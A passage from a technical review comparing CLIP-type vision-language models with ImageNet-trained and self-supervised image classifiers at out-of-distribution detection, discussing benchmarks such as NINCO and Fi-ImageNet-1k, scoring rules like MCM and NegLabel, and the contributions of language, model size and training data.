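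The ResNet-50's best score uses the MCM formula with class averages of image features in place of encoded names. Because CLIP uses the same kind of rule, the ResNet-50's 62.1% can be compared with CLIP's results fairly directly. CLIP-B/16 trails it by about 18 points and CLIP-L/14 by 5. The transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k has a much larger lead, letting through about a third as many outliers as CLIP-B/16 when it uses the Mahalanobis score. The same type of model had lost to CLIP in 2022.

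More recent scoring rules for CLIP narrow the gap a little. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) proposes LogitGap, which is an image's largest similarity minus the average of the next-largest ones, computed over the best-matching fifth of the class names. With CLIP-B/16 on three difficult sets, NINCO, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD, the average FPR95 was 81.6% for energy, 78.8% for MCM, 75.2% for LogitGap and 74.9% for a version of LogitGap that chooses the number of names automatically. The rules differ by at most about seven points, while MCM's FPR95 is 36 points higher on these three sets than on the four sets of 2022, so for CLIP the choice of outliers matters a good deal more than the choice among these rules.

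CLIP does have an advantage on obviously synthetic images. Bitterwolf and colleagues also built 17 sets of these, such as plain black images, and counted a detector as failing a set if it accepted more than 10% of it. The Mahalanobis score failed several of these sets on at least 21 of 26 networks. With one ConvNeXt, it accepted every black image, which a camera with a covered lens could produce. Zero-shot CLIP did well on these tests. The ImageNet-21k transformer that did best on NINCO also rejected the black, white and grey images, so this weakness depends on the network as well as the score.

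### Near and far outliers on OpenOOD

The OpenOOD benchmark separates near outliers (NINCO and SSB-hard) from far ones (iNaturalist, textures and OpenImage-O), so the two families of detectors can be compared on each. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared the benchmark's leaderboard results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k with their own evaluation of CLIP detectors. The table shows some of these results, in AUROC.

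| Detector | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, softmax | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| ResNet-50, nearest neighbours | 71.10 | 90.18 |
| ResNet-50, SCALE | 81.36 | 96.53 |
| CLIP-B/16, MCM | 68.90 | 91.33 |
| CLIP-L/14, MCM | 73.28 | 91.45 |
| CLIP-L/14, NegLabel | 77.89 | 94.77 |

Whether CLIP outperforms the ResNet-50 in this table depends largely on which score is used with the ResNet-50, since the network itself is the same throughout. MCM on CLIP-L/14 is 6.2 points better than the softmax score on far outliers and 2.7 points worse on near ones. It beats nearest neighbours by small margins on both, while CLIP-B/16 does so only on far outliers. SCALE, which rescales the network's features before computing an energy-type score, beats MCM in every comparison, by 5 points on far outliers and by 8 to 12 on near ones.

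SCALE's result shouldn't count as typical of ImageNet classifiers. Researchers have tried many scores on this benchmark, and picking the best one afterwards favors the family of detectors that has had more attempts. SCALE also depends heavily on the network. When Rozumnyi and colleagues applied it to a Swin V2 transformer on a harder test, its AUROC was 46.7%, slightly worse than guessing. Another leaderboard entry, CombOOD, has 95.22% on near outliers and 90.24% on far ones with the same ResNet-50. That would put it 14 points ahead of SCALE on the near set and make near outliers easier to detect than far ones. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues left CombOOD out of their further tests because of implementation problems, so its results are a weak basis for any conclusion about CLIP.

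NegLabel is a zero-shot method that gives CLIP a second list of names, for things outside the task. With it, CLIP-L/14 outperforms the softmax ResNet-50 on both kinds of outlier but still does worse than SCALE.

CLIP's advantage also depends on the length of the class list. With only 200 of ImageNet's classes as the task and the same outlier sets, MCM on CLIP-B/16 reached 84.60% on near outliers and 96.90% on far ones. A small ResNet-18 trained on those 200 classes reached 83.34% and 90.13% with softmax, so CLIP did better on both, at least against a plain baseline. Going from 200 classes to 1,000 lowered MCM's result on near outliers by 15.7 points. The softmax classifiers lost 7.3, although the larger task also used a larger network, which probably reduced the drop. Longer lists contain more names that an outlier might resemble, and they seem to hurt CLIP more.

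CLIP's robustness also helps when the ID images look unusual. In a separate test, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues added corrupted and stylised pictures of ImageNet classes to the ID images, which a detector should still accept. They used NINCO as the near outliers, iNaturalist as the far ones, and the softmax score for both models. On ordinary ID images, a ResNet-18 beat zero-shot CLIP-B/16 on NINCO by 77.7% to 75.1%. With the shifted images included, CLIP won by 66.2% to 63.9%, and its lead on iNaturalist grew from 1.5 points to 5.7. Both models got worse, but the ResNet-18 declined more, presumably because it began to mistake unusual ID images for outliers. CLIP's advantage may therefore be larger than on clean benchmarks for users whose photographs differ from ImageNet's.

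### Fi-ImageNet-1k

The hardest test so far dates from September 2026 and takes its outliers from ImageNet itself. An earlier project, ReImageNet, which shares two authors with the new benchmark, had relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet-1k validation images and left 2,597 without a class. Rozumnyi and colleagues set out to identify what those images show. Two annotators examined each one using a description written by GPT-5.4, a reverse image search, the original label and two lists of ImageNet classes that it might be confused with. A third annotator also reviewed any image they disagreed on, and everyone who reviewed an image had to agree on it.

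They returned to the ID pool 962 images that did show an ImageNet class, and set aside 980 as ambiguous. The remaining 655, covering 522 concepts, became the benchmark Fi-ImageNet-1k. More than half show a close relative of the class on the original label, such as a different breed or a related species. Others are more obvious mistakes, such as a picture of a Denison barb, a small striped fish, labelled as an electric ray in ImageNet.

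Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 scores on each of eight image classifiers, and seven scores on each of eight zero-shot models using only the names of ImageNet's classes. The table shows each model's best FPR95 and best AUROC. Accuracy is measured against the corrected labels.

| Model | Accuracy | Best FPR95 | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Image classifiers* | | | |
| ResNet-50 | 84.9 | 80.2 | 74.2 |
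| SwinV2-B | 89.2 | 73.3 | 77.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89.1 | 69.2 | 80.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 89.3 | 69.0 | 81.4 |
| DINOv2-g, linear probe | 89.1 | 68.7 | 77.5 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 90.3 | 67.8 | 83.1 |
| EVA02-L | 91.5 | 65.0 | 84.2 |
| DINOv3-7B, linear probe | 90.1 | 64.4 | 81.0 |
| *Zero-shot models* | | | |
| CLIP-B/16 | 73.5 | 87.0 | 69.1 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 81.3 | 84.0 | 72.7 |
| AIMv2-L | 83.2 | 82.9 | 76.6 |
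| MetaCLIP2-H | 86.6 | 76.3 | 79.8 |
| PE-Core-L | 88.4 | 76.2 | 80.0 |
| OpenCLIP-H | 88.5 | 72.5 | 81.1 |
| SigLIP-SO400M | 87.8 | 71.8 | 80.3 |
| SigLIP2-g | 88.6 | 71.8 | 81.0 |

Every detector here does badly, and even the best accepts nearly two thirds of the outliers. OpenAI's two original CLIP models are close to the bottom. Even the ResNet-50 has a lower FPR95 than either, but the difference is small. With 655 images, the 95% margin of error on each figure can reach 3.9 points, and the ResNet-50's result is the best from three times as many scores. With the plain softmax score, its FPR95 was 85.8%, between those of the two CLIP models.

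Five of the six newer zero-shot models, which learned from other collections of images and text, clearly beat the ResNet-50. The exception, AIMv2-L, has a higher FPR95 than the ResNet-50. The best of the newer models are about seven points behind the best classifiers on FPR95, but OpenCLIP-H and SigLIP2-g are level with DINOv3-7B on AUROC. The ResNet-50 is the only classifier in the table trained only on ImageNet-1k. The others first learned from ImageNet-21k, from very large sets of unlabelled images, or from both. Most of the newer zero-shot models therefore suggest that web-scale pretraining beats training on ImageNet-1k alone, but zero-shot detectors do not beat the best image classifiers.

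### Whether the selection of images favours one family

Some benchmarks are biased by design. ImageNet-O, for example, consists of images that a ResNet-50 had labelled with high confidence, which puts ResNets at a disadvantage. Rozumnyi and colleagues didn't use any detector's errors to choose their images. A vision-language model supplied one of the lists of similar classes used to check that an image matched none of them, but the annotators made that decision.

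The source of the images could still bias the result. ImageNet's creators searched the web for each class name and had people verify the results, so every image in Fi-ImageNet-1k was once judged to show an ImageNet class. The training set came from the same process and presumably contains the same mistakes. If some training photographs labelled "electric ray" show barbs, a classifier trained on them has learned to treat barbs as electric rays, and a Mahalanobis detector has included them in the class mean. That would handicap the image classifiers, making their lead over CLIP more impressive. CLIP may have a similar problem. A search for "electric ray" probably found the barb because those words appeared near it on a web page, and CLIP learned from web images paired with this kind of text. Nobody has measured either effect, so it is unclear which is larger.

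Fi-ImageNet-1k's outliers also passed through the same collection process as the ID images, so they don't differ in style or source, and a detector has to rely on the object itself. On OpenOOD, CLIP did best on the far outliers, which do differ in style, so a test without such differences is bound to favor it less. This is a reason to treat Fi-ImageNet-1k as a measure of near-OOD detection only.

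### What a list of other names changes

All the zero-shot results in the table above come from detectors that know only the names of the task's classes. NegLabel adds names from outside the task. It computes exp(cosine / 0.01) for every name on both lists, and the score is the share of the total that belongs to the task's classes:

NegLabel score = Σ over task names / (Σ over task names + Σ over other names)

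When the second list contains "Denison barb", the photograph of the barb can match that name, which lowers the photograph's score. If the list has no suitable name, most of the similarity stays with the ImageNet fish that looks closest. NegLabel normally draws its second list from WordNet, keeping the entries least similar to the task's classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tried a list of about 19,600 names, made by asking GPT-5.4 for 20 close siblings of every ImageNet class.

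The siblings changed the ranking on Fi-ImageNet-1k. CLIP-L/14's FPR95 fell from 84.0% to 63.3%, slightly better than the best image classifier's, and SigLIP2-g's fell from 71.8% to 51.3%. The WordNet list helped much less and made two of the eight models worse. With the 522 correct names of the outliers, FPR95 fell to 21.5% for CLIP-L/14 and 6.0% for SigLIP2-g. No real detector could have that list, but with it these models can tell most of the outliers from the ID classes.

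These gains come with two caveats. GPT-5.4 wrote the sibling lists and also described the images for the annotators, who kept an image only if they could name its subject, so the benchmark may favour concepts that GPT-5.4 is likely to list. The siblings are also much less useful for outliers that resemble nothing in ImageNet, as the next table shows. It gives FPR95 on several outlier sets, with the zero-shot results averaged over all eight models. The classifier columns use the best of the 21 scores on each set, chosen after seeing the results, so they somewhat overstate the classifiers' performance.

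| Outlier set | ResNet-50 | Mean of 8 classifiers | Zero-shot, MCM | Zero-shot, WordNet list | Zero-shot, sibling list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 31.4 | 5.0 | 41.8 | 1.2 | 40.4 |
| Textures | 33.7 | 24.9 | 55.3 | 66.4 | 72.4 |
| Places | 64.9 | 35.5 | 58.7 | 47.7 | 73.4 |
| ImageNet-O | 69.2 | 34.2 | 60.8 | 57.6 | 53.4 |
| NINCO | 59.4 | 27.9 | 60.9 | 44.9 | 50.4 |
| SSB-hard | 73.1 | 49.0 | 78.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 |
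| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 80.2 | 69.7 | 79.7 | 74.6 | 58.6 |

The zero-shot models beat the average classifier on plants with a WordNet list, and on Fi-ImageNet-1k with a sibling list. The classifiers win on the other five sets, often by a wide margin. Plain MCM never beats the average classifier, and it roughly matches the ResNet-50 on NINCO and Fi-ImageNet-1k. Rozumnyi and colleagues report figures for fifteen outlier sets in total, and MCM beats the ResNet-50 by more than one point on only two of them: ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen to fool a ResNet-50, and Places, where most images contain an ImageNet class.

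## What language contributes

Language may help CLIP through the captions used in pretraining or through the class names used in scoring. The effect of the class names is easier to isolate because researchers can compute scores with and without text on the same CLIP encoder.

### Class names against labelled images

Ming and colleagues tested the following scores on CLIP-B/16, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the task. The table gives averages, in percent, over the plant, SUN, Places and texture outliers.

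| Score | What represents the classes | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cosine | Class names | 83.6 | 69.1 |
| MCM | Class names | 90.8 | 42.7 |
| Mahalanobis | Averages of image features | 73.1 | not given |
| Softmax | Linear probe trained on labelled images | 82.0 | 59.9 |
| Energy | The same linear probe | 92.3 | 35.9 |

MCM is compared with Mahalanobis to test whether vision-language features beat visual features alone. Both methods use the same image encoder, and only MCM uses text. MCM's AUROC is 17.6 points higher, which seems to show that vision-language features are better. But the two methods differ in more than their prototypes. Mahalanobis also replaces the cosine with a distance scaled by the covariance matrix, and it drops the softmax. Removing the softmax alone lowers MCM's AUROC by 7.2 points, to 83.6%.

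The energy result weakens the case for text. The probe uses no class names at test time, yet its AUROC is 1.5 points higher than MCM's and the share of outliers it accepts is about 7 points lower. Energy also leads on the larger CLIP-L/14, with 93.5% to MCM's 91.5%. So CLIP's image features contain enough information to match MCM without text, but Mahalanobis fails to extract it. However, the probe needs labelled ImageNet photographs, while MCM needs only 1,000 class names. On these figures, text contributes by replacing the whole labelled training set, with a loss of two points of AUROC or less.

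The energy result is less certain than it looks. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of only 88.2% for energy on CLIP-B/16, which would put it below MCM. The paper's row for energy has identical figures for Places and textures, so it probably contains a copying error. But the largest logit, which energy approximates, also averaged 88.2% in the same tests, so one wrong figure can't explain the whole difference. The two groups may have trained their classifiers differently.

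*Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives a third set of figures. It lists energy at 91.5% and nearest neighbours at 91.0%, both among the methods that need training or fine-tuning, and MCM at 90.8%. The good text-free scores therefore fall between about 88% and 92%, and MCM is within that range, so neither approach has a clear lead when the text-free detector may use labelled images.

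The choice of baseline also explains a prominent claim in Ming and colleagues' abstract, that MCM beats a common visual baseline by 13.1 points of AUROC on a hard task. The task is to separate images of ten ImageNet classes from outliers in twenty similar classes, such as wolves from dogs. MCM reached 98.7% and the visual baseline, Mahalanobis, reached 85.6%. But a fine-tuned CLIP with the ordinary softmax score, which also doesn't use text to score the images, reached 98.3%. When the researchers swapped the two sets of classes, the fine-tuned model had a slightly lower FPR95 than MCM (12.5% against 12.9%).

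### Why Mahalanobis suits CLIP's features badly

Ming and colleagues point out that the covariance matrix is hard to estimate with few images and many classes. That is a fair concern for small datasets, but ImageNet has 1.28 million training images for a matrix with only a few hundred rows. CLIP's training loss is a better explanation.

CLIP's loss uses cosines, so it ignores the length of a feature vector, which can vary for reasons unrelated to the class. Plain Mahalanobis distance depends on length, and the comparison on CLIP did not apply Müller and Hein's correction, which divides each vector by its length.

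The loss also never compares one image with another. It pulls a photograph of a husky towards its own caption, which might mention snow, a sledge or the dog's name. An ImageNet classifier, by contrast, learns to give every husky the same label. CLIP's husky embeddings are therefore likely to be more scattered, and less like the single Gaussian cloud that the Mahalanobis score assumes. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) argues more generally that CLIP learned distances between images and texts, so a detector that compares images with images, or texts with texts, relies on distances that the training did not optimise.

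*An Information-theoretical Framework for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) argues that existing CLIP-based scores in effect estimate pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict. This may help explain why image-text similarity works well, since matching images to captions plausibly teaches CLIP that kind of association. The training does not give the similarity of two images the same meaning.

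Still, image-to-image distances on CLIP can work very well. Ming and colleagues also tested Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background often indicates the type of bird. The outliers show other things, such as boats, against the same backgrounds. Mahalanobis beat MCM on this test, with an AUROC of 99.6% against 98.4% and an FPR95 of 2.2% against 5.9%. The fine-tuned model with the softmax score had an FPR95 of 39.6%, which they attribute to the model learning the misleading link between bird and background.

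Mahalanobis results on CLIP also vary widely between papers. For the same encoder and four outlier sets as in the table above, Hu and colleagues report an AUROC of 61.5%, almost 12 points lower, and an FPR95 of 98.9%, which is worse than random scoring. Because this baseline is so sensitive to implementation, it is a poor measure of what text adds.

### Are class names in the wrong place?

Hu and colleagues argue that text embeddings make poor class prototypes for images. They start from an ideal case in which labelled images are available. Each image i has a feature vector zᵢ of length one, and each class y gets a prototype w_y, also of length one. They choose the prototypes that minimise the usual classification loss. The best prototype for class y then points in the direction of

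Σ (1 − pᵢ) zᵢ over images in class y, minus Σ pᵢ zᵢ over all other images

where pᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives class y for image i. Images of the class pull the prototype towards themselves and other images push it away, and the images that the classifier gets most wrong count most. The result is a weighted sum of image features, so it must lie in the space S that those features span.

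The embedding r_y of a class name need not lie in S. The part of r_y outside S is at right angles to every image feature, so it can't bring r_y any closer to the best prototype. This gives a lower bound on the squared distance between the two:

‖r_y − w_y‖² ≥ 2 (1 − length of the part of r_y inside S)

They call this mismatch the modality gap and conclude that better prompts alone can't remove it.

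The bound is correct, but it may well be zero in practice. CLIP-B/16 has 512-dimensional features, and any 512 linearly independent image vectors span the entire space. With 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, S will be the whole space unless all the features lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. If S is the whole space, it contains every text embedding, and the formula does not guarantee a gap. Hu and colleagues also cite earlier measurements showing that CLIP's image and text features occupy separate regions, and those measurements are better evidence for a gap than the theorem is.

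A gap also need not harm MCM. Suppose every class name is displaced from its ideal position by the same vector g. Ignoring the small effect of rescaling the vectors to length one, an image's similarity to every name then changes by the same amount, z·g, which the softmax cancels. Only displacements that differ between classes can therefore change MCM's ranking of the images. A shared displacement can still change the ranking by largest cosine, because z·g differs from image to image.

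Another difficulty is that the ideal prototypes are ideal for classification, not necessarily for detecting outliers. A linear probe solves nearly the same problem, and Zhao and colleagues report 79.4% ImageNet accuracy for it, against 67.0% for class names. Yet with the softmax score, the probe is much worse than class names at detecting outliers, with an AUROC of 82.0% against 90.8%. The two use different temperatures, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows that prototypes can improve classification of known classes while making it harder to reject unknown ones.

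The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem. Hu and colleagues' detector uses embeddings of the 1,000 class names and 10,000 other names from NegLabel as its initial prototypes, then adjusts them as test images arrive. If an image's NegLabel score is at least 0.95, the detector treats the image as in-distribution and adjusts the class prototypes to fit better. If the score is 0.05 or less, it adjusts the prototypes for outliers instead. For scores in between, it leaves all the prototypes unchanged. The detector uses CLIP's own text-based predictions in place of the missing labels.

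On the four usual outlier sets, this lowered FPR95 from 25.4% for NegLabel to 12.8%. On the near outliers of OpenOOD it fell from 69.5% to 52.9%. Part of the gain may come from the test images themselves, since the detector learns from a stream that includes the outliers, while NegLabel scores each image in isolation. AdaNeg, an earlier method that also learns from the stream, is a fairer comparison. Combined with NegLabel, it had an FPR95 of 18.9% on the four sets and 67.5% on the near outliers, so the new method's lead remains, especially on near outliers. (These figures are best compared within the paper. It gives MCM an AUROC of 60.1% on the near outliers, almost nine points below what Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found for CLIP-B/16.)

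Moving prototypes towards the images therefore seems to help, but this still relies heavily on text for the starting points, the choice of images to learn from and the provisional labels. Two other methods combine names and images more directly. Wang, Riddell and colleagues, in *Mitigating the Modality Gap*, attribute many false positives to outliers that resemble the text prototypes, and add prototypes made from ID images. Zhang, Xu and Xiang (2024), in *Vision-Language Dual-Pattern Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also find that ID images help CLIP beyond what text provides. These results suggest that names and images carry partly different information.

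### DINOv2 against encoders trained with captions

Training on captions may also have given CLIP better image features. Zhao and colleagues tested this with DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. It learned in part by matching different views of the same image and filling in hidden patches. They compared it with several encoders of the same ViT-B size, including OpenAI's CLIP and a similar model with a different loss, SigLIP. The task used all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The text-free encoders used nearest neighbours, and the CLIP-type encoders used whichever of four scores worked best.

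DINOv2, which was trained without text, had an average FPR95 of 29.3% on plants, SUN, Places and textures using nearest neighbours. The SigLIP model had 54.2% using the best of four scores, one of which was nearest neighbours. DINOv2 therefore won by at least 24.9 points when both models used nearest neighbours, so captions are not necessary for good detection features.

It is less clear that captions make the features worse. Nearest-neighbour scoring compares images with images, which is closer to how DINOv2 was trained than to how CLIP-type models learned to match images with captions. DINOv2's detector also used ImageNet photographs as references, while MCM uses no reference images. The table shows how the comparison with OpenAI's CLIP changes with the detection score. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95, from Zhao and colleagues.

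| Score | CLIP-B/16 | DINOv2, ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax on a trained classifier | 82.0 / 59.9 | 89.4 / 40.9 |
| Largest logit | 88.2 / 53.4 | 89.1 / 41.7 |
| Energy | 88.2 / 56.6 | 86.8 / 52.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | not given | 92.7 / 29.3 |
| MCM | 90.8 / 42.7 | needs a text encoder |

DINOv2 easily outperforms CLIP with softmax scoring. With energy scoring, CLIP has the higher AUROC and DINOv2 the lower FPR95. If Ming and colleagues' energy result for CLIP is right (92.3 AUROC, 35.9 FPR95), CLIP outperforms DINOv2 on both metrics with energy. The two encoders' best AUROCs are then within half a point of each other, but DINOv2's best FPR95 is still nearly seven points lower.

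DINOv2's advantage over MCM is also uneven. DINOv2 accepted 3.0% of the outliers on plants, compared with 30.9% for MCM, and 35.3% on textures, compared with 57.8%. On the two sets of scenes, they were within two points of each other. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned both encoders on ImageNet with their own method, the difference in average FPR95 shrank to 3 points (17.0% for DINOv2 and 20.0% for CLIP), although the CLIP version still used text in its score.

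In the same tests, an image classifier trained only on ImageNet-1k and scored with nearest neighbours had an FPR95 of 38.0% and an AUROC of 91.0%, both slightly better than MCM's. This, too, suggests that a reference set of images can make up for a lack of text.

### Fine detail and the 8.9% result

Zhao and colleagues think captions teach a model too little about fine detail. A caption describes the image as a whole, whereas DINOv2 was trained to predict hidden patches. Their most striking evidence is that DINOv2 averaged an FPR95 of 8.9% on two difficult sets, NINCO and ImageNet-O, while SigLIP averaged 77.2%.

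The 8.9% is hard to reconcile with other results. That average requires an FPR95 of 17.8% or less on NINCO, even if DINOv2 made no errors on ImageNet-O. The best network in Bitterwolf and colleagues' NINCO comparison had 27.5%. Rozumnyi and colleagues' eight classifiers, two of them built on the much larger DINOv2-g and DINOv3-7B, averaged about 31% on the two sets together, even with the best of 21 scores. One of those eight could have done much better than the average, so this doesn't prove the 8.9% wrong. But the 8.9% would also mean that DINOv2 performs far better on the difficult sets than on the four standard ones, where its FPR95 was 29.3%. The figure needs replication before anyone relies on it.

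Hu and colleagues' 52.9% on near outliers is only a partial check because it averages NINCO with SSB-hard instead of ImageNet-O, and SSB-hard is probably harder than ImageNet-O.

A separate experiment gives more believable support for the idea about detail. Zhao and colleagues drew 1,000 random classes from OpenImages as the task and 1,000 others as outliers, then made a harder set of outliers from the same broader categories as the task's classes. DINOv2 with nearest neighbours had an FPR95 of 8.2% on the random outliers and 17.2% on the related ones, compared with 23.3% and 45.0% for MCM. However, the classifier trained on ImageNet-1k, which never had to fill in hidden patches, also beat MCM on both, with 15.0% and 33.2%. Access to reference images may explain much of the difference.

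On Fi-ImageNet-1k, where fine detail should matter a great deal, OpenCLIP-H using only class names had a higher AUROC than a probe on DINOv2-g, although its FPR95 was slightly worse. This is also evidence against a general weakness with fine detail in caption-trained models.

Broader comparisons do not isolate the effect of captions either. Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi (2024), in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, built tests in which ID images and outliers come from the same dataset, such as different models of car or different kinds of aerial view, so that a detector could not rely on differences in image style. They varied the pretraining data, the training objective and the score, and found that large pretrained models clearly helped without fine-tuning, though fine-tuning remained better for some tasks.

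In *Representation Trajectories Matters*, de la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) applied the same image-only scores to a wide range of frozen encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP 2, DINOv2 and DINOv3. They warn that differences between encoder families are not causal evidence, because the models also differ in data, size and optimisation.

Their own method records how an image's features change from layer to layer and penalises changes that are unusual for ID images. Adding this to nearest neighbours lowered FPR95 in all twelve combinations of three encoders (DINOv2 and two CLIP models) and four benchmarks, by 13 points on average. The final features of both kinds of encoder evidently leave out useful information, so comparing only those features can't show how much a network learned from either type of training.

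### The argument from a shared semantic space

Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for language in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*. They argue that an image-only detector looks for unusual visual statistics, so it may miss an outlier that looks like an ID image but shows a different kind of thing. CLIP places images and descriptions in one space, organised by meaning. If the task includes chairs, a photograph of a car should match "a photo of a chair" less well than a photograph of a chair would, and it may match a phrase such as "an unrelated object" better, so the detector can use both signals.

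Three observations about CLIP are used to argue that language helps OOD detection. On average, an ID image is more similar to its own class name than to any other. The highest similarity to any class name is also higher for ID images than for outliers. Finally, subtracting the similarity to an "outlier" phrase separates the two groups further, which explains why methods such as NegLabel help. These observations describe how a text-based detector works, but they don't compare it with an image-only score on the same encoder, which might do as well.

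One of the measurements also looks odd. Lee and colleagues report an average similarity of about 0.51 between an ID image and its own class name, and about 0.22 for the best wrong name, but Ming and colleagues found nearly all of CLIP's similarities between 0.1 and 0.3. An average gap of 0.29 is also hard to reconcile with CLIP-B/16's 67% accuracy on ImageNet, where a wrong name is the best match for a third of the images.

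The claim that text improves on images rests on an inequality:

performance of the joint system ≥ min(performance with images only, performance with text only)

The inequality is too weak to support Lee and colleagues' conclusion that a joint system generally does at least as well as images alone. It only requires the joint system to do at least as well as the worse of the image-only and text-only detectors. As they acknowledge, a detector that ignores the image can do no better than chance, so the inequality guarantees only chance performance. If the image-only detector has an AUROC of 92% and the text-only one 50%, a joint system with 51% satisfies it. Their conclusion requires the joint system to do at least as well as the better detector, which is a substantive claim that needs evidence.

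The evidence is a comparison on the same four outlier sets as before. CLIP-B/16 reached an AUROC of 92.6% and an FPR95 of 32.9%. The best image-only detector, a ResNet-50 with the largest logit as its score, reached 87.8% and 52.6%. Several baseline averages differ by up to about two points from the rows they summarise, but correcting them would not change the winner. CLIP's lead of nearly five points in AUROC looks substantial.

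However, the image-only detectors were a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-1k, and all four scores used the classifiers' outputs rather than distances between features. None ran on CLIP's image encoder. The comparison therefore changes the encoder and its training data as well as the use of text. Better image-only detectors close most of the gap. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the ImageNet-1k classifier with nearest neighbours scored 91.0%, and DINOv2 scored 92.7%. On CLIP's own encoder, Ming and colleagues' energy score reached 92.3%. These results come from different papers, so differences of a few tenths of a point are not meaningful, but the results show little sign of an advantage that only a shared semantic space could provide.

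Lee and colleagues also gave their detector as many phrases for outliers as there were class names, whereas MCM uses no outlier phrases. Language may contribute most by supplying such phrases. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, adding NegLabel's list of other names raised CLIP-B/16's AUROC from 90.8% to 94.2% and cut FPR95 from 43.9% to 25.4%, with the same image encoder and no new images. The text-free scores on this encoder did not reach that level. A vision-only detector could also learn from examples of outliers, but someone would have to collect photographs of them, while CLIP needs only a list of words.

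But Lee and colleagues found that their CLIP detector's performance depended strongly on how they worded the prompts and fell when they corrupted the text, while moderate noise in the images barely affected it. A detector that compares images only with other images avoids this weakness because it uses no prompts.

### Same images, with and without captions

Testing whether captions improve the encoder requires training on the same images with and without captions. Two studies come close to this, but neither measures outlier detection. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated why CLIP classifies shifted images so well. They collected the original Flickr text for part of ImageNet and used it to compare training on captions with training on labels. They concluded that the diversity of the training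 images was the main cause and that language supervision contributed little or nothing.

That result concerns classification under covariate shift. It makes captions a less likely explanation for CLIP's strengths in general, but it does not settle whether captions help CLIP detect outliers.

In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained encoders with and without text on the same web images. The text-free encoders improved faster with scale and matched CLIP-type encoders on visual question answering and standard vision tasks, including classification. So web images can produce comparable features without captions, at least for those tasks. The researchers did not test whether the features also separate outliers from ID images.

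Researchers could use pairs of encoders like these to test the effect of captions directly. They could give both encoders the same ImageNet reference images and compare how well each detects near outliers that contain no ID objects, scoring with both nearest neighbours and normalised Mahalanobis distance. If the caption-trained encoder did better on both scores, the captions would have improved its features. If the two tied, any remaining advantage of CLIP would have to come from its training images or from the names it uses at test time.

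## What model size and data size contribute

CLIP differs from an ImageNet classifier in scale as well as in its use of language. Scale can mean the number of parameters (the values a network learns), the number of training images, or the range of concepts in those images. Adding one photograph each of a thousand new animals widens the range of concepts, while adding a thousand more photographs of huskies increases the number of images by the same amount without adding any concepts.

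In practice, model size, dataset size and the range of classes grow together. ImageNet-21k has about 11 times as many images as ImageNet-1k and 21 times as many classes. The web collections used for CLIP-type models are larger and broader still, and researchers tend to train their largest networks on them.

### Larger CLIP encoders

CLIP-B/16 and CLIP-L/14 learned from the same 400 million image-text pairs, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of network size. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the in-distribution set, Ming and colleagues found that the larger model lowered MCM's average FPR95 from 42.74% to 38.17%. FPR95 fell by about 9 points on each of the two scene datasets and 2.5 points on the plant dataset, but rose by 2 points on the texture dataset.

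The type of network mattered less. RN50x4, a ResNet-style CLIP model with 178 million parameters, reached an average AUROC of 89.97%, against 90.77% for CLIP-B/16, which has 150 million. RN50x4 accepted more of the plant images (44.5% against 30.9%) but did slightly better on the other three sets.

Adaloglou and colleagues tested larger encoders, including two trained on LAION-2B, an open collection of two billion image-text pairs. The table gives AUROC on NINCO, the hand-checked near-OOD set, for MCM and for the energy score on two linear probes. One probe was trained on ImageNet's true labels, and the other on the class names CLIP matched to the training images.

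| Image encoder | Parameters | Training pairs | MCM | Probe, CLIP's labels | Probe, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86 million | 400 million | 72.4 | 75.7 | 79.2 |
| ViT-L | 303 million | 400 million | 78.5 | 83.8 | 86.3 |
| ViT-H | 631 million | 2 billion | 83.0 | 84.9 | 89.8 |
| ViT-G | 1,843 million | 2 billion | 83.4 | 88.7 | 90.4 |

Only two pairs of rows, the first two and the last two, compare model sizes on the same data. Going from ViT-B to ViT-L raised AUROC by 6 to 8 points. Going from ViT-H to ViT-G nearly tripled the parameters but added less than a point for MCM and for the probe with true labels, though almost 4 points for the other probe. Both the network and the data changed between ViT-L and ViT-H, so the gain there can't be attributed to either one.

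Model size seems to help most with difficult outliers. On plants, MCM's AUROC stayed between 89.6% and 91.0% across all four encoders, and ViT-G accepted more plants than ViT-B (56.5% versus 52.2%). On NINCO, MCM's AUROC rose from 72.4% for ViT-B to 83.4% for ViT-G, though some of that gain may come from the larger training set.

Differences between papers can be larger than any of these effects. Ming and colleagues reported that CLIP-B/16 accepts 30.9% of the plants, while Adaloglou and colleagues reported 52.2%. Adaloglou and colleagues attribute the gap to the earlier paper's use of a CLIP version trained on different web data. If so, changing the data had a large effect at a fixed model size. But the two papers agree to within 3 points on SUN and textures, and the same large gap on plants appears for ViT-L. A different training set would probably have changed the other results too, so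 the cause may lie elsewhere in the set-up.

### Pretraining on ImageNet-21k

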